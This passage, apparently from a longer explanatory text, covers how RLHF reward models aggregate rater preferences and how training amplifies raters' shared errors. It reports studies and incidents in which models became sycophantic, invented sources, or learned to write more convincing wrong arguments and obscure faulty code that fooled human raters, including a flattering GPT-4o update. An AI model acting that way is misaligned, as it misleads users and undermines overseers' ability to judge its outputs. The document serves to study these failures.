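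Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) point out in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* that when raters compare some pairs more often than others, the scores depend on which pairs they happened to compare. If raters never compare A with C, a reward model trained on separate labels scores A 0.69 above B and B 0.69 above C. It then predicts that 80% of raters prefer A to C, when only a third do. Pásztor and colleagues cite reports of cycles in both human and AI labels, and would rather train a model to predict the result of each comparison than to give each output a score.

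Majority votes can form a cycle even when one output is best. If three outputs have a true order and three independent raters judge each pair, each being right 60% of the time, the majorities form a cycle about 23% of the time. When outputs do differ in quality, equal scores after a cycle may only mean that the developer has too little evidence to rank them.

A different problem arises when the reward model is too simple to score each output independently. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study linear reward models, which score each output by a weighted sum of fixed features. They prove that training with the Bradley-Terry loss, or with any of a broad class of similar losses, can produce a model that scores one output above another even when every rater prefers the second.

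Their proof uses a case with two features, which we can picture as length and sources. Most raters like both but care much more about sources, and the rest simply dislike length. Everyone then prefers a reply that is slightly shorter and has slightly more sources than another. But if the other outputs in the data differ mainly in length, the best-fitting weights may reward length so strongly that the longer reply scores higher.

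Majority labels fix only part of this. Ge and colleagues show that a linear model fitted to them will reproduce the majorities' ranking whenever a linear model can represent it. But the fitted model may still reverse a unanimous preference, as may any linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority. Ge and colleagues also design a rule that meets both requirements. It ranks responses from the top down, each time choosing the one with the highest Copeland score among those that a linear model can place next without reversing a unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports an algorithm that violates these two requirements less often than a linear Bradley-Terry model does, including on real preference data.

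Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. Training a large reward model usually adjusts both the features and their weights, so how often these models make such mistakes is an open question. Even without these mistakes, the scores would only be guaranteed to be consistent with the votes.

### How voting changes the size of the scores

When each prompt has only two outputs, the Borda count and the Copeland score pick the same winner. Majority labels still change how far apart the reward model's scores are, and that gap affects what the policy produces.

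Suppose 60% of raters prefer one style of answer across many similar prompts. If the developer trains on each rater's label separately, the fitted reward gap is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If five independent raters judge each item and the developer keeps only the majority label, that style gets 68.3% of the labels and the gap becomes log(0.683/0.317), or 0.77. The raters' opinions haven't changed, but the reward model now predicts that 68% of them prefer the style.

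The reinforcement learning stage can widen the difference further. It maximises the score minus the penalty described earlier, β log(π/π₀), for moving away from the original model. At the best policy, this penalised reward is the same for every output, because otherwise moving probability towards a better-rewarded output would still bring a gain. For two outputs, this means

odds in the trained policy = odds in the original model × exp(gap/β).

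If the original model produces both styles equally often and β is 0.5, a gap of 0.41 makes the policy use the favoured style 69% of the time (odds of 2.25 to 1). A gap of 0.77 raises that to 82% (4.6 to 1).

| Raters who prefer the output | Gap, separate labels | Gap, majority of five | Policy odds, separate labels | Policy odds, majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.77 | 2.25 | 4.6 |
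| 70% | 0.85 | 1.64 | 5.4 | 26 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 2.79 | 16 | 265 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 4.75 | 81 | About 13,400 |

The developer can largely undo this by raising β. A majority vote of five roughly doubles every gap in the table, so doubling β to 1 brings the odds back to 2.15 in the first row and 116 in the last. A small β also sharpens separate labels. At β = 0.1, a 60% preference becomes odds of 58 to 1 without any voting. A developer who keeps vote shares to preserve disagreement therefore also has to avoid setting the penalty β too low.

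### When sharper scores help

If the disagreement is noise around a correct answer, sharper scores are an improvement. When each rater has a 60% chance of recognising the valid proof, the developer wants large odds in favour of that proof, rather than a policy that writes invalid proofs 40% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies when most raters are wrong. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer the worse output on a group of misleading items, and that the reward model can tell these items from others. With β at 0.5, separate labels lead to odds of 5.4 to 1 in favour of the worse output, and majority labels lead to odds of 26 to 1. The developer can't tell from the votes alone which side is right, so can't sharpen only the correct preferences.

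If raters disagree because their tastes differ, the reward model should learn how they are split. Xiao and colleagues consider a case in which three out of five people prefer one response and two prefer another. A model that always gives the first response ignores the minority, so they propose that it should give the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. Training on each rater's separate label allows this if β is 1 and the original model produced both responses equally often. With majority labels, the developer would have to raise β to get the same split.

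Matching the shares is a standard of fairness, but it doesn't satisfy the most users. If 60% of users like a formal tone and the chatbot picks its tone at random in the same proportions, users get the tone they like 52% of the time on average (0.6² + 0.4²). If the chatbot is always formal, 60% of users always get the tone they like, but the other 40% never do. Asking users which tone they want would serve both groups better than either policy.

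With more than two outputs, a policy may fail to match people's preferences even if it is trained on separate labels. In the example with A, B and C, if β is 1 and the starting odds are equal, the fitted scores lead to a policy that produces A 38% of the time, B 51% and C 11%, although nobody put C first. Xiao and colleagues would divide the raters into groups whose preferences a set of scores can represent, and give each group influence in proportion to its size. That yields 60% for A, 40% for B and nothing for C. They suggest approximating these targets by the share of raters who put each output first, which requires more raters and more labels than most projects collect.

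Raters may also disagree because they answered different questions, and combining their answers into a single score can then be harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on data from Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, in which raters chose the more helpful reply in some comparisons and the less harmful reply in others. They tested the models on pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons preferred the harmful reply 3.7% of the time, the model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons 52.4% of the time, and the model trained on both 25.1% of the time.

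The researchers then trained a reward model that gives each reply a range of possible scores, wide where the labels conflict. When they judged each reply by the bottom of its range, at the first percentile, the rate of preferring the harmful reply fell to 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary reward model. Recording the disagreement helped only because the researchers also counted it against a reply. When they used the average of the range instead, the new model preferred the harmful reply 32.1% of the time, more often than the ordinary one.

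### Majority labels and vote shares in training

A developer who has several labels per item can train on the majority label or on the share of votes. Training on each rater's label separately amounts to using the share. If five raters split 3–2, for example, their five losses add up to five times the loss for a single label of 0.6. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) treats such a share as an estimate of the true probability that a person prefers the output. The estimate is rough for one item. If that probability is 60%, all five raters will still choose the output about 8% of the time. These errors average out over many items, but the error from majority voting does not, because the majority of five raters will choose the output about 68% of the time instead of 60%.

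Majority labels also discard information. For estimating the true share of raters who prefer a response, a majority label from five raters is worth about 3.3 individual labels when that share is 60%, and about 2.7 when it is 70%. A reward model with limited data should therefore learn the raters' preferences faster from the shares than from majority labels, provided that the raters are independent and about equally careful.

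Training on vote shares and training on majority labels can even favour different styles. Suppose that on 65% of posts, 70% of raters prefer the fuller summary, and on the other 35% of posts, 95% prefer the shorter one. A reward model that can't tell the two kinds of post apart learns only from the totals. The fuller style loses on vote shares, with 47% of the votes, but wins about 54% of the majority labels from panels of five. If the majority preference is right on every post, majority labels lead to the better summary on 65% of posts and shares on only 35%. But shares may be the better guide if near-unanimous votes mark the posts where a wrong choice does most harm.

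Experiments give some support to softer labels. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that soft labels, which lie between 0 and 1, reduced the damage from incorrect preference data, as did reversing labels that were probably wrong. A likely reason is that training on a hard label keeps widening the gap between two scores, while training on a label of 0.7 stops widening it at 0.85. On the tenth of the data with the weakest preferences, whose labels the researchers had reversed, soft labels worked better when combined with a margin, an adjustment to the score gap required by the loss function. On another part of the data, however, soft labels made almost no difference.

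Muhumuza and colleagues found similarly mixed results with hate-speech classifiers. Training on vote shares made the classifiers less confident in their wrong answers but barely changed their accuracy. Confidence may matter little when a classifier only has to pick a label, but in RLHF it affects the policy, because the size of the reward gap between two outputs determines how often the policy produces each one.

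*Diverging Preferences* (2024) trains reward models on majority labels and on every rater's individual label, then examines the score gaps on items where raters agree and on items where they don't. This directly tests whether a reward model's scores obscure disagreement among raters. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) includes a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels in its comparisons, which use four datasets with several labels per item. It holds back part of each dataset for validation, so the same raters supplied the training and validation labels. Such a test can show which labels better predict these raters' preferences, but researchers would need gold labels to find out which labels lead to better outputs.

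## What happens when a model is trained on the raters' shared errors?

Suppose a language model invents a source in 2% of its replies, and 80% of raters prefer a reply with an invented source to an otherwise similar reply without one. If raters compare two replies to each prompt, exactly one reply has an invented source in about 4% of comparisons. Raters therefore mislabel only about 3% of the data, which a developer might accept.

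The dataset reflects how often the original model invented sources, but training can change that rate. A reward model fitted to these labels scores a reply with an invented source log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, higher than one without. The trained policy then invents sources in 25% of its replies if β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model, is 0.5, and in 95% if β is 0.2. With β at 0.5, training on the majority label of five independent raters raises the share from 25% to 84%.

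Random errors do less harm than shared ones. If each label has a 30% chance of being wrong regardless of what the replies contain, the reward model learns a smaller score gap between good and bad replies but still scores the good ones higher. With limited data, some replies get scores that are too high by chance, and the policy will drift towards them. More labels reduce this problem, but they don't remove errors the raters share, such as preferring replies that cite invented sources.

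### When training makes a trait more common

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general rule. They assume that training reaches the best possible policy, which real training only approximates. That policy is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × w(y)/W, with w(y) = exp(r(x, y)/β),

where π₀ is the original model and W is the average weight w of its outputs. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) Training therefore reweights what the original model would have written, and the weight grows exponentially with the score.

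Let g(y) measure some trait of an output, such as 1 if it endorses a user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The average of g under the trained policy is the original model's average of g × w, divided by W. Subtracting the original average of g gives

change in g = [average of (g × w) − (average of g) × (average of w)] / W = Cov(g, w)/W.

The averages on the right and the covariance are over the original model's outputs. Because W is positive, a trait becomes more common exactly when its covariance with the weight is positive. This holds whether the reward model scores the trait highly because the trait is good or because raters overrate it.

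For a trait that an output either has or lacks, the rule becomes

odds after training = odds before training × m₁/m₀,

where m₁ is the average weight of outputs with the trait and m₀ that of outputs without it. In the example of invented sources with β at 0.5, m₁/m₀ is 16. Shapira and colleagues point out that a model which almost never agrees with false beliefs gives training almost nothing to amplify. That is true when the ratio is modest, but the example began at 2% and a smaller β was enough to reach 95%.

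When β is large, training is weak and w is close to 1 + r/β, so only the average scores of the two groups matter. When β is small, a few very high scores can dominate the average weight. Suppose every reply that agrees with the user scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth, an unusually clear explanation, scores 5. Agreeing replies have the higher average score, 1 against 0.5, and at β = 5 they also have the higher average weight, 1.22 against 1.17, so agreement becomes slightly more common. At β = 1, corrections have an average weight of 15.7 against 2.7, so agreement becomes rarer. If a few flattering replies are exceptionally persuasive, agreement can instead become rarer with light training and more common with stronger training. A lightly trained test model may therefore change in the opposite direction from the final model.

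A developer can get a similar effect without further training, by having the model write N outputs and keeping the one with the highest score. For this method, called best-of-N, Shapira and colleagues show that

change in g = N × Cov(g, Uᴺ⁻¹),

where U is the share of the original model's outputs that score no higher than the given one. If every reply with an invented source outscored every reply without one, the best of 64 would contain an invented source 73% of the time, although the model writes one only 2% of the time.

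### How much bias is enough?

Shapira and colleagues then ask what raters must do for the reward model to favour agreement. They consider pairs in which one reply endorses the user's false belief and the other corrects it. If P is the share of raters who prefer the agreeing reply in such a pair, the raters' bias is

B = average of log[P/(1 − P)] over these pairs.

Suppose the raters' preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model and the developer has unlimited data. The difference between the two fitted scores in each pair then equals log[P/(1 − P)], so agreeing replies score B higher on average. If B is positive, weak training makes agreement more common on that prompt.

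It isn't enough that raters usually favour agreement, because B also depends on how lopsided the exceptions are. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the agreeing reply in nine-tenths of the pairs. In the remaining tenth, the agreeing reply is absurd and only 1% prefer it. Raters then favour agreement 54% of the time, but B is

0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09,

and the reward model scores corrections higher on average. Shapira and colleagues prove that such cases exist however often raters favour agreement. In practice, the exceptions soon have to be implausibly extreme. If 90% of raters preferred agreement in the ordinary pairs, B would be negative only if fewer than about one rater in 390 million preferred it in the rest. A strong shared preference for agreement will therefore almost always show up in the scores.

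Real preferences rarely fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. If all true and predicted shares lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the predictions for these pairs are wrong by ε on average, then

score gap in favour of agreement ≥ B − ε/[δ(1 − δ)].

With shares between 10% and 90% and an average error of three percentage points, B must exceed 0.33 to guarantee that agreement scores higher than correction. A uniform 58% preference for agreement would give a B of about this size. Below that threshold, either one can score higher. In one constructed case with four replies, B is 0.32 but the fitted score for correction is 0.07 higher.

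Raters might favour replies that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but don't test, that the second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, as Anthropic's early raters and Chatbot Arena's voters did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' figures fit this conjecture only partly, since Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims but Anthropic's raters hardly did.

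### What public reward models favour

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement with the user. They took quiz questions and either added a user's mistaken hint, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure", or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, trained on human comparisons and ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the replies.

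On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, replies that agreed with the user's mistake had a higher average score than truthful ones, so the scores would reward a policy for repeating the mistake. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer. On most prompts, the reward models still gave truthful replies the higher average score, even though they had learned from fallible raters.

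The researchers next divided the prompts by which kind of reply scored higher and applied best-of-N to a different language model. As N grew, the chosen replies became more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement scored higher and less sycophantic on the others. This is a fairly weak test of the theory because the researchers used the same reward model to sort the prompts and choose the replies, though it does show that the scores carry over to text from another model. They also found that this model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it, but this is a single pair of models.

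The 30 to 40% figure may also partly reflect style. Replies written to support the user are probably more encouraging and less hedged, and reward models may score that style higher regardless of agreement. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or tone.

### Subtracting the bias

If a developer knows which trait raters overrate, the formula for the odds suggests a correction. Shapira and colleagues subtract a penalty λ from the score of any reply that endorses a false belief, where

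λ = β log(m₁/m₀) if m₁ is greater than m₀, and 0 otherwise.

The penalty makes the average weights of the two groups equal, so the trained model agrees with false beliefs exactly as often as the original did. Of all policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the original, this one is closest to the policy ordinary training would have produced in terms of KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. A simpler version uses one penalty for all prompts.

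Shapira and colleagues prove this but leave testing it to future work. They cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made best-of-N outputs less sycophantic. The method requires a reliable way to detect agreement, even when it is only implied, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it. Developers must also identify which beliefs are false, or the method would penalise replies for confirming what users get right. It can only correct biases that someone has noticed, so invented sources would go unpenalised if nobody had checked the sources.

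### Can training make people worse judges?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a policy against a reward model, which imitates human approval, makes the policy's wrong outputs more convincing to people. That would be more troubling than a policy raising its score with text that any person would reject, because such text would be easy to catch.

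For reading comprehension, the researchers used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments). Each question came with the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. Three to five readers with no time limit had established which answer was correct. A language model picked an answer and argued for it. The researchers trained one version of the model with a task-specific reward model, which imitated people's verdicts on such arguments, and another with a general reward model learned from Chatbot Arena votes.

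For programming, the researchers used APPS, a set of coding problems with an average of 34 tests each. They had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. This reward was meant to resemble raters' own checks, since raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Its correlation with raters' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between different raters' verdicts (0.63).

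Thirty-five people hired online, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, then judged answers to 250 reading questions. They could see the passage and had three minutes for each answer. Ten engineering and computer science students judged programs for 250 problems, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Raters earned more money for correct verdicts, never saw the same question twice, and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

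| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before training | Wrong verdicts, after training | Wrong outputs approved, before training | Wrong outputs approved, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. Raters approved more outputs after training, by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points respectively, but the outputs' accuracy barely improved.

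In the first row, a rater's competence fell from 57.1% to 41.5%, crossing the 50% threshold above which majority voting helps. If competence were the same on every item and errors were independent, a majority of five would have been right 63% of the time before training and 34% after it. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show why a developer can't measure competence once and rely on it afterwards. Competence fell because the outputs changed, even though the raters were the same. If the developer then collects new comparisons on the trained model's outputs, as the usual procedure allows, the new labels may be worse than the old ones.

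Error rates rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% on programs, so the decline was not due to a few gullible people. The result for programs is the least certain statistically, with only ten raters and a p-value of 0.049. Raters put in at least as much effort after the model was trained. On reading questions they used the full three minutes both before and after training, and on programs they spent slightly longer afterward (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

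Wen and colleagues also found that before training, the model's invented evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and an argument might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and raters found the invented evidence more convincing. In one case the model made up statistics about academic publishing, and a rater cited them as the reason for agreeing.

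The faulty programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Raters relied more on their own tests, and some faulty programs passed all of those tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, while the earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but was easier to recognize as faulty.

As a check, the researchers trained models with a reward for being correct. Those models did become more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled raters far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

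### A dispute over the experiment

Wen and colleagues describe their method as a standard form of RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and dispute this description in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). In the reading task, the reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. They therefore had almost no basis for judging whether an answer was correct, though they could still reward an argument for sounding good.

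The model under training usually couldn't find the answer either, because the code cut each passage to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of its usual length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that about 86 to 88% of the shortened ones no longer had enough information to answer the question. In their own runs of the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

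They then repeated the training with the general reward model. Using roughly the original set-up, they got the original pattern, in which the reward rose and accuracy slipped. They next gave both models the full passage, replaced the language model with a newer one that could read longer texts, had it reason before answering, and revised the reward model's instructions. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72%. (A separate training curve shows a rise from 36% to 70%.)

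In another run, the researchers kept the other changes but removed the passage from the reward model's input and shortened it again for the policy. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage accounts for most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text alone doesn't explain the decline in the original run. The researchers did not separate the effects of the new model and the new instructions.

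The original team replied that the limits were part of the design. Human raters with little time can't check a long text either, and judges in earlier research had not seen the whole passage. It also said that training software commonly cuts long inputs short, and that it had never rewarded the model for deceiving people. Chandna and colleagues answered that the original paper didn't mention these limits, and that judges in the earlier research had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

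The reply is more persuasive about the reward model than about the policy. Many raters judge claims they have no time to check, and a reward model without the passage is a crude imitation of them. A developer would have much less reason to hide the passage from the policy, which has to answer the question. Under the covariance formula, if neither model can identify the correct answer, training can improve only persuasiveness, because correctness hardly covaries with the reward while persuasiveness does. Once both models have the passage, training can raise the reward by making answers more accurate.

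Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so the measured fall in raters' accuracy still holds for the outputs that Wen and colleagues tested. They also did not retrain with the task-specific reward, which produced the rise from 42.9% to 58.5%, although that reward model also lacked the passage. Their work undermines the claim that ordinary training would have such a large effect. However, a model can become more accurate and more persuasive at once, and they did not measure whether people found the remaining 28% of wrong answers harder to recognise.

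Their criticism of the programming experiment is milder. The experiment's code shortened roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. They ran only exploratory checks on this task and did not repeat the training. Rewarding programs for passing two easy tests is also closer to what a hurried developer might do. The programming result is therefore the better evidence that training can teach a model to exploit gaps in raters' checks, even though only ten raters took part.

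### A flattering version of ChatGPT

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. In a well-documented case of flattery, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

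The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes that the new signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account, attributes the sycophancy to excessive attention to short-term feedback.

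This explanation is plausible but relies on OpenAI's own account. The company called it an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, which included fresher data and the use of remembered information about users. The ratings also came from users judging replies to their own messages, so the case is weaker evidence about hired raters who judge other people's conversations.

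OpenAI also failed to catch the problem before release. It had tried the new version on a small group of users, who seemed to like it, and its automatic evaluations mostly looked good. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval. Asking users whether they liked the model could not reveal that training had made it sycophantic, because their answers had the same bias as the thumbs-up ratings. A larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident.

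OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for sycophancy and would treat problems such as deception and unreliable behaviour as reasons to block a release. It promised to block releases based on testers' judgement even when trials with users look good, so that a few experts who notice a problem can overrule a majority of satisfied users.

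## Should the budget go to more raters, better raters or checks?

Developers with a fixed budget for preference data can collect more labels from a larger crowd, pay more per label for a few experts, or replace some labels with automatic checks. The best choice depends on whether raters' errors are random or shared.

### One label per item or several?

Suppose the budget pays for 10,000 labels, and raters have competence 0.7 on every item and err independently.

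| Labels per item | Items | Final label right | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 70.0% | 1,600 |
| 3 | 3,333 | 78.4% | 1,075 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 83.7% | 908 |

The last column is a rough measure of how much a developer can learn from the data:

signal = items × (2p − 1)²,

where p is the probability that the final label is right. A perfect label adds 1 to the signal and a coin toss adds nothing.

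The formula follows from a problem that Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, studied. They ask how to find the more accurate of two classifiers, which could be two reward models that each pick one of two outputs. On every item where the models disagree, the label counts in favour of one of them. If the better model's accuracy is higher by ε, its lead grows by (2p − 1)ε per item on average. The probability that it fails to finish ahead is at most

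exp(−items × (2p − 1)² × ε²/2).

By this measure, three votes per item beat one only if the majority raises 2p − 1 by a factor of more than √3, or about 1.73, but the factor is never more than 1.5. At competence 0.7 it is 1.42, so three votes on one item are worth about two single labels on different items. Dorner and Hardt proved that one label per item is best for a large enough budget, and they found no exception in more than four billion smaller cases.

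For example, suppose one reward model is right on 72% of items, another is right on 70%, and their errors are independent. With 10,000 single labels, a developer identifies the better model about 89% of the time. If the same number of labels is grouped into majorities of three or five, the figure falls to about 85% or 83%, respectively. A developer could also buy a third label only when the first two disagree. This requires 2.42 labels per item on average and raises the signal for majorities of three to about 1,330, still below the 1,600 for single labels.

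### When repeated labels win

Developers often collect extra labels for test sets, but Dorner and Hardt show that this is usually wasteful if the aim is to rank models. Extra labels make more sense if the developer needs to know a model's exact accuracy. A reward model that is right on 90% of items would match a single label from these raters 66% of the time, and the majority vote of five raters 77% of the time.

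Repeated labels can also be a better use of the budget when new items are expensive. In the example, three labels per item give more signal for the money than one if preparing an item costs more than about one label. Having a lawyer write a realistic prompt costs much more than having a language model write two replies.

Another exception is when raters' errors favour the worse model. Suppose only the better model is right on 15% of items, which depend on obscure facts, and raters judge these correctly 60% of the time. On another 5%, only the worse model is right, and raters judge these correctly 90% of the time. With single labels, the worse model leads by one percentage point on average. With majorities of five, the better model leads by about half a point. But if raters were usually wrong about the obscure facts, extra votes would increase the worse model's lead.

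Training a model is a different problem from ranking two finished ones. In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) trained decision trees on 12 datasets with known answers, after flipping some labels at random to imitate raters' mistakes. On a mushroom dataset, when 60% of the labels were right, collecting more labels for the same 100 items worked better than adding new items. When 80% were right but there were only 50 items, adding new items worked better, because even perfect labels on 50 items would not have been enough to learn the task.

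When an item cost three times as much as a label and labels were right 60% of the time, five labels per item beat one on 11 of 12 datasets and tied on the twelfth. The signal formula predicts this result, but not the success of repeated labels on the mushroom data, where new items were free. Repeated labels may have helped there because decision trees can fit individual wrong labels instead of averaging them out. For language models, Dorner and Hardt cite a 2021 study by Chen, Yu and Bowman in which money was better spent on new items than on repeated labels at realistic noise levels.

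Sheng and colleagues got more from repeated labels by choosing which items to relabel. They calculated the probability that an item's current majority was wrong, given its votes and no prior knowledge of the raters. This is about 31% after a 2–1 vote, 6% after a 3–0 vote and almost zero after a 600–400 vote. Combining this probability with the trained models' uncertainty about each item gave an average accuracy of 79.5%, compared with 73.7% when every item received extra labels in turn. Relabelling the most evenly split items did worse in the long run, because the method kept requesting labels for a few contested items and never rechecked items on which the raters had agreed on the wrong label.

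A related method, in *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024), stops buying labels for an image once confidence in the answer is high enough. In simulations, this covered about 50% more images for the same money with accurate labellers, and about 23% more with less reliable ones. Both methods handle random noise, but if 70% of raters share a mistake, a few more votes will make the wrong answer look certain and labelling will stop.

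### Evidence from preference data

The largest test on preference data was more about checking labels than repeating them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to a small starting set barely improved a reward model. Training on 290,000 curated comparisons produced a model that beat the previous best open one, which was almost nine times its size. People verified fewer than 500,000 comparisons, and an automatic process curated the rest. Each human check took an estimated 10 seconds to 5 minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70. This is good evidence that adding more comparisons without checking them may not help much. It doesn't show whether a second vote on each item would have helped, because curation also changes which items remain.

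Simulated labels let researchers vary quality and quantity separately. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) trained reward models on 5,000 to 40,000 labels, with error rates from 5% to 38%. Ordinary classifiers consistently did better than Bradley-Terry models trained on the same number of labels, and improved more steadily with more labels. A developer may therefore be able to improve its reward model by changing the training method before buying more labels.

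*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) recommends buying labels for pairs of outputs that the current reward model scores almost equally, and spending more in early rounds of training. The paper used an artificial judge to label pairs and assumed that every pair costs the same to label. Human raters may find closely scored pairs unusually hard. If their competence falls from 0.7 to 0.6, each label carries a quarter as much signal.

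Another option is to have raters choose the best of several outputs. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) advises choosing from a larger set when human labels are scarce, and collecting more comparisons from smaller sets when labels are cheap. However, it underestimates the work of choosing from a larger set, because it puts the number of pairwise comparisons needed to find the best of N outputs at log₂ N. That is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which takes N − 1 comparisons. Finding the best of eight outputs therefore takes seven comparisons rather than the three its formula gives.

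### How much better must an expensive label be?

The signal formula also shows when paying more per label breaks even. If a label costs c times as much, 2p − 1 must be √c times as large. The table shows how competent a more expensive rater must be to match the signal from cheaper raters on the same budget.

| Cheap rater's competence | Label costs 2 times as much | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
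| 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.95 | Impossible |

If errors are random and crowd labels are right 70% of the time, even a perfect expert's label isn't worth ten times the price of a crowd label. If crowd labels are barely better than chance, a moderately good expert's label is worth that much. On items where the crowd is usually wrong, buying more crowd labels only strengthens the wrong preference.

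Experiments with real models favour good labels more than this table does. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) priced good labels at $1 and weak ones at $0.10, and averaged results over five tasks with two possible answers each. The best choice was to buy only weak labels with $64 or less, a mixture with $256 to $1,024, and only good labels above that. This is probably because about a thousand good labels were enough for the model to learn these tasks, so extra labels added little. The signal formula ignores such limits, and may also understate the harm if the weak labels contain systematic errors.

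### Gold items

Before paying for experts, a developer can find out which of its current raters are accurate. The usual method is to mix gold items, which have known answers, into ordinary work and use the results to screen, weight or pay raters. Unlike methods that estimate reliability from agreement, this one can identify a rater who is right when most others are wrong.

Screening can raise the signal a lot if some raters guess. Suppose half of 100 raters have competence 0.9, the other half guess, with competence 0.5, and the budget again covers 10,000 judgements. Without screening, the average competence is 0.7 and the signal is 1,600. If each rater first judges 20 gold items and needs at least 15 correct answers to continue, 99% of the good raters and 2% of the guessers pass. The test uses 2,000 judgements, but the other 8,000 come from raters with an average competence of about 0.89,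 and the signal rises to about 4,900.

Raters can respond strategically to such tests. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, model a company that pays a bonus to raters who pass. Raters then have reason to put in just enough effort to pass, which leaves them so close to the threshold that the result depends partly on luck. With n gold items, the variance of the pass-or-fail result falls in proportion to 1/√(n log n), much more slowly than if raters' effort were fixed. Going from 25 gold items to 100 would divide the variance by only about 2.4.

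The researchers conclude that gold items should have clear answers and look like ordinary work, and suggest using a few tens to a hundred of them. In their test with 90 raters on the online platform Prolific, those who answered every gold item correctly were also more accurate on the remaining items. This accuracy gap was wider for realistic gold items than for obvious attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option.

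However, Liu, Cai and colleagues chose as gold items the comparisons about which a reward model was most certain. Such predictions matched human labels more than 90% of the time on most of six datasets, which shows that they reflect consensus. A reward model that has learned to favour invented sources may be very certain that a reply containing one is better. Raters who checked the source would then be marked wrong on that gold item. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest having experts filter the list, which matters most when raters share a bias. Experts can also add items with hidden errors, such as a dead link, to test whether raters look for them.

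Testing is costly when each rater does little work. For the average *HelpSteer3-Preference* rater, 20 gold items would have nearly doubled the workload.

### Sending difficult items to experts or AI judges

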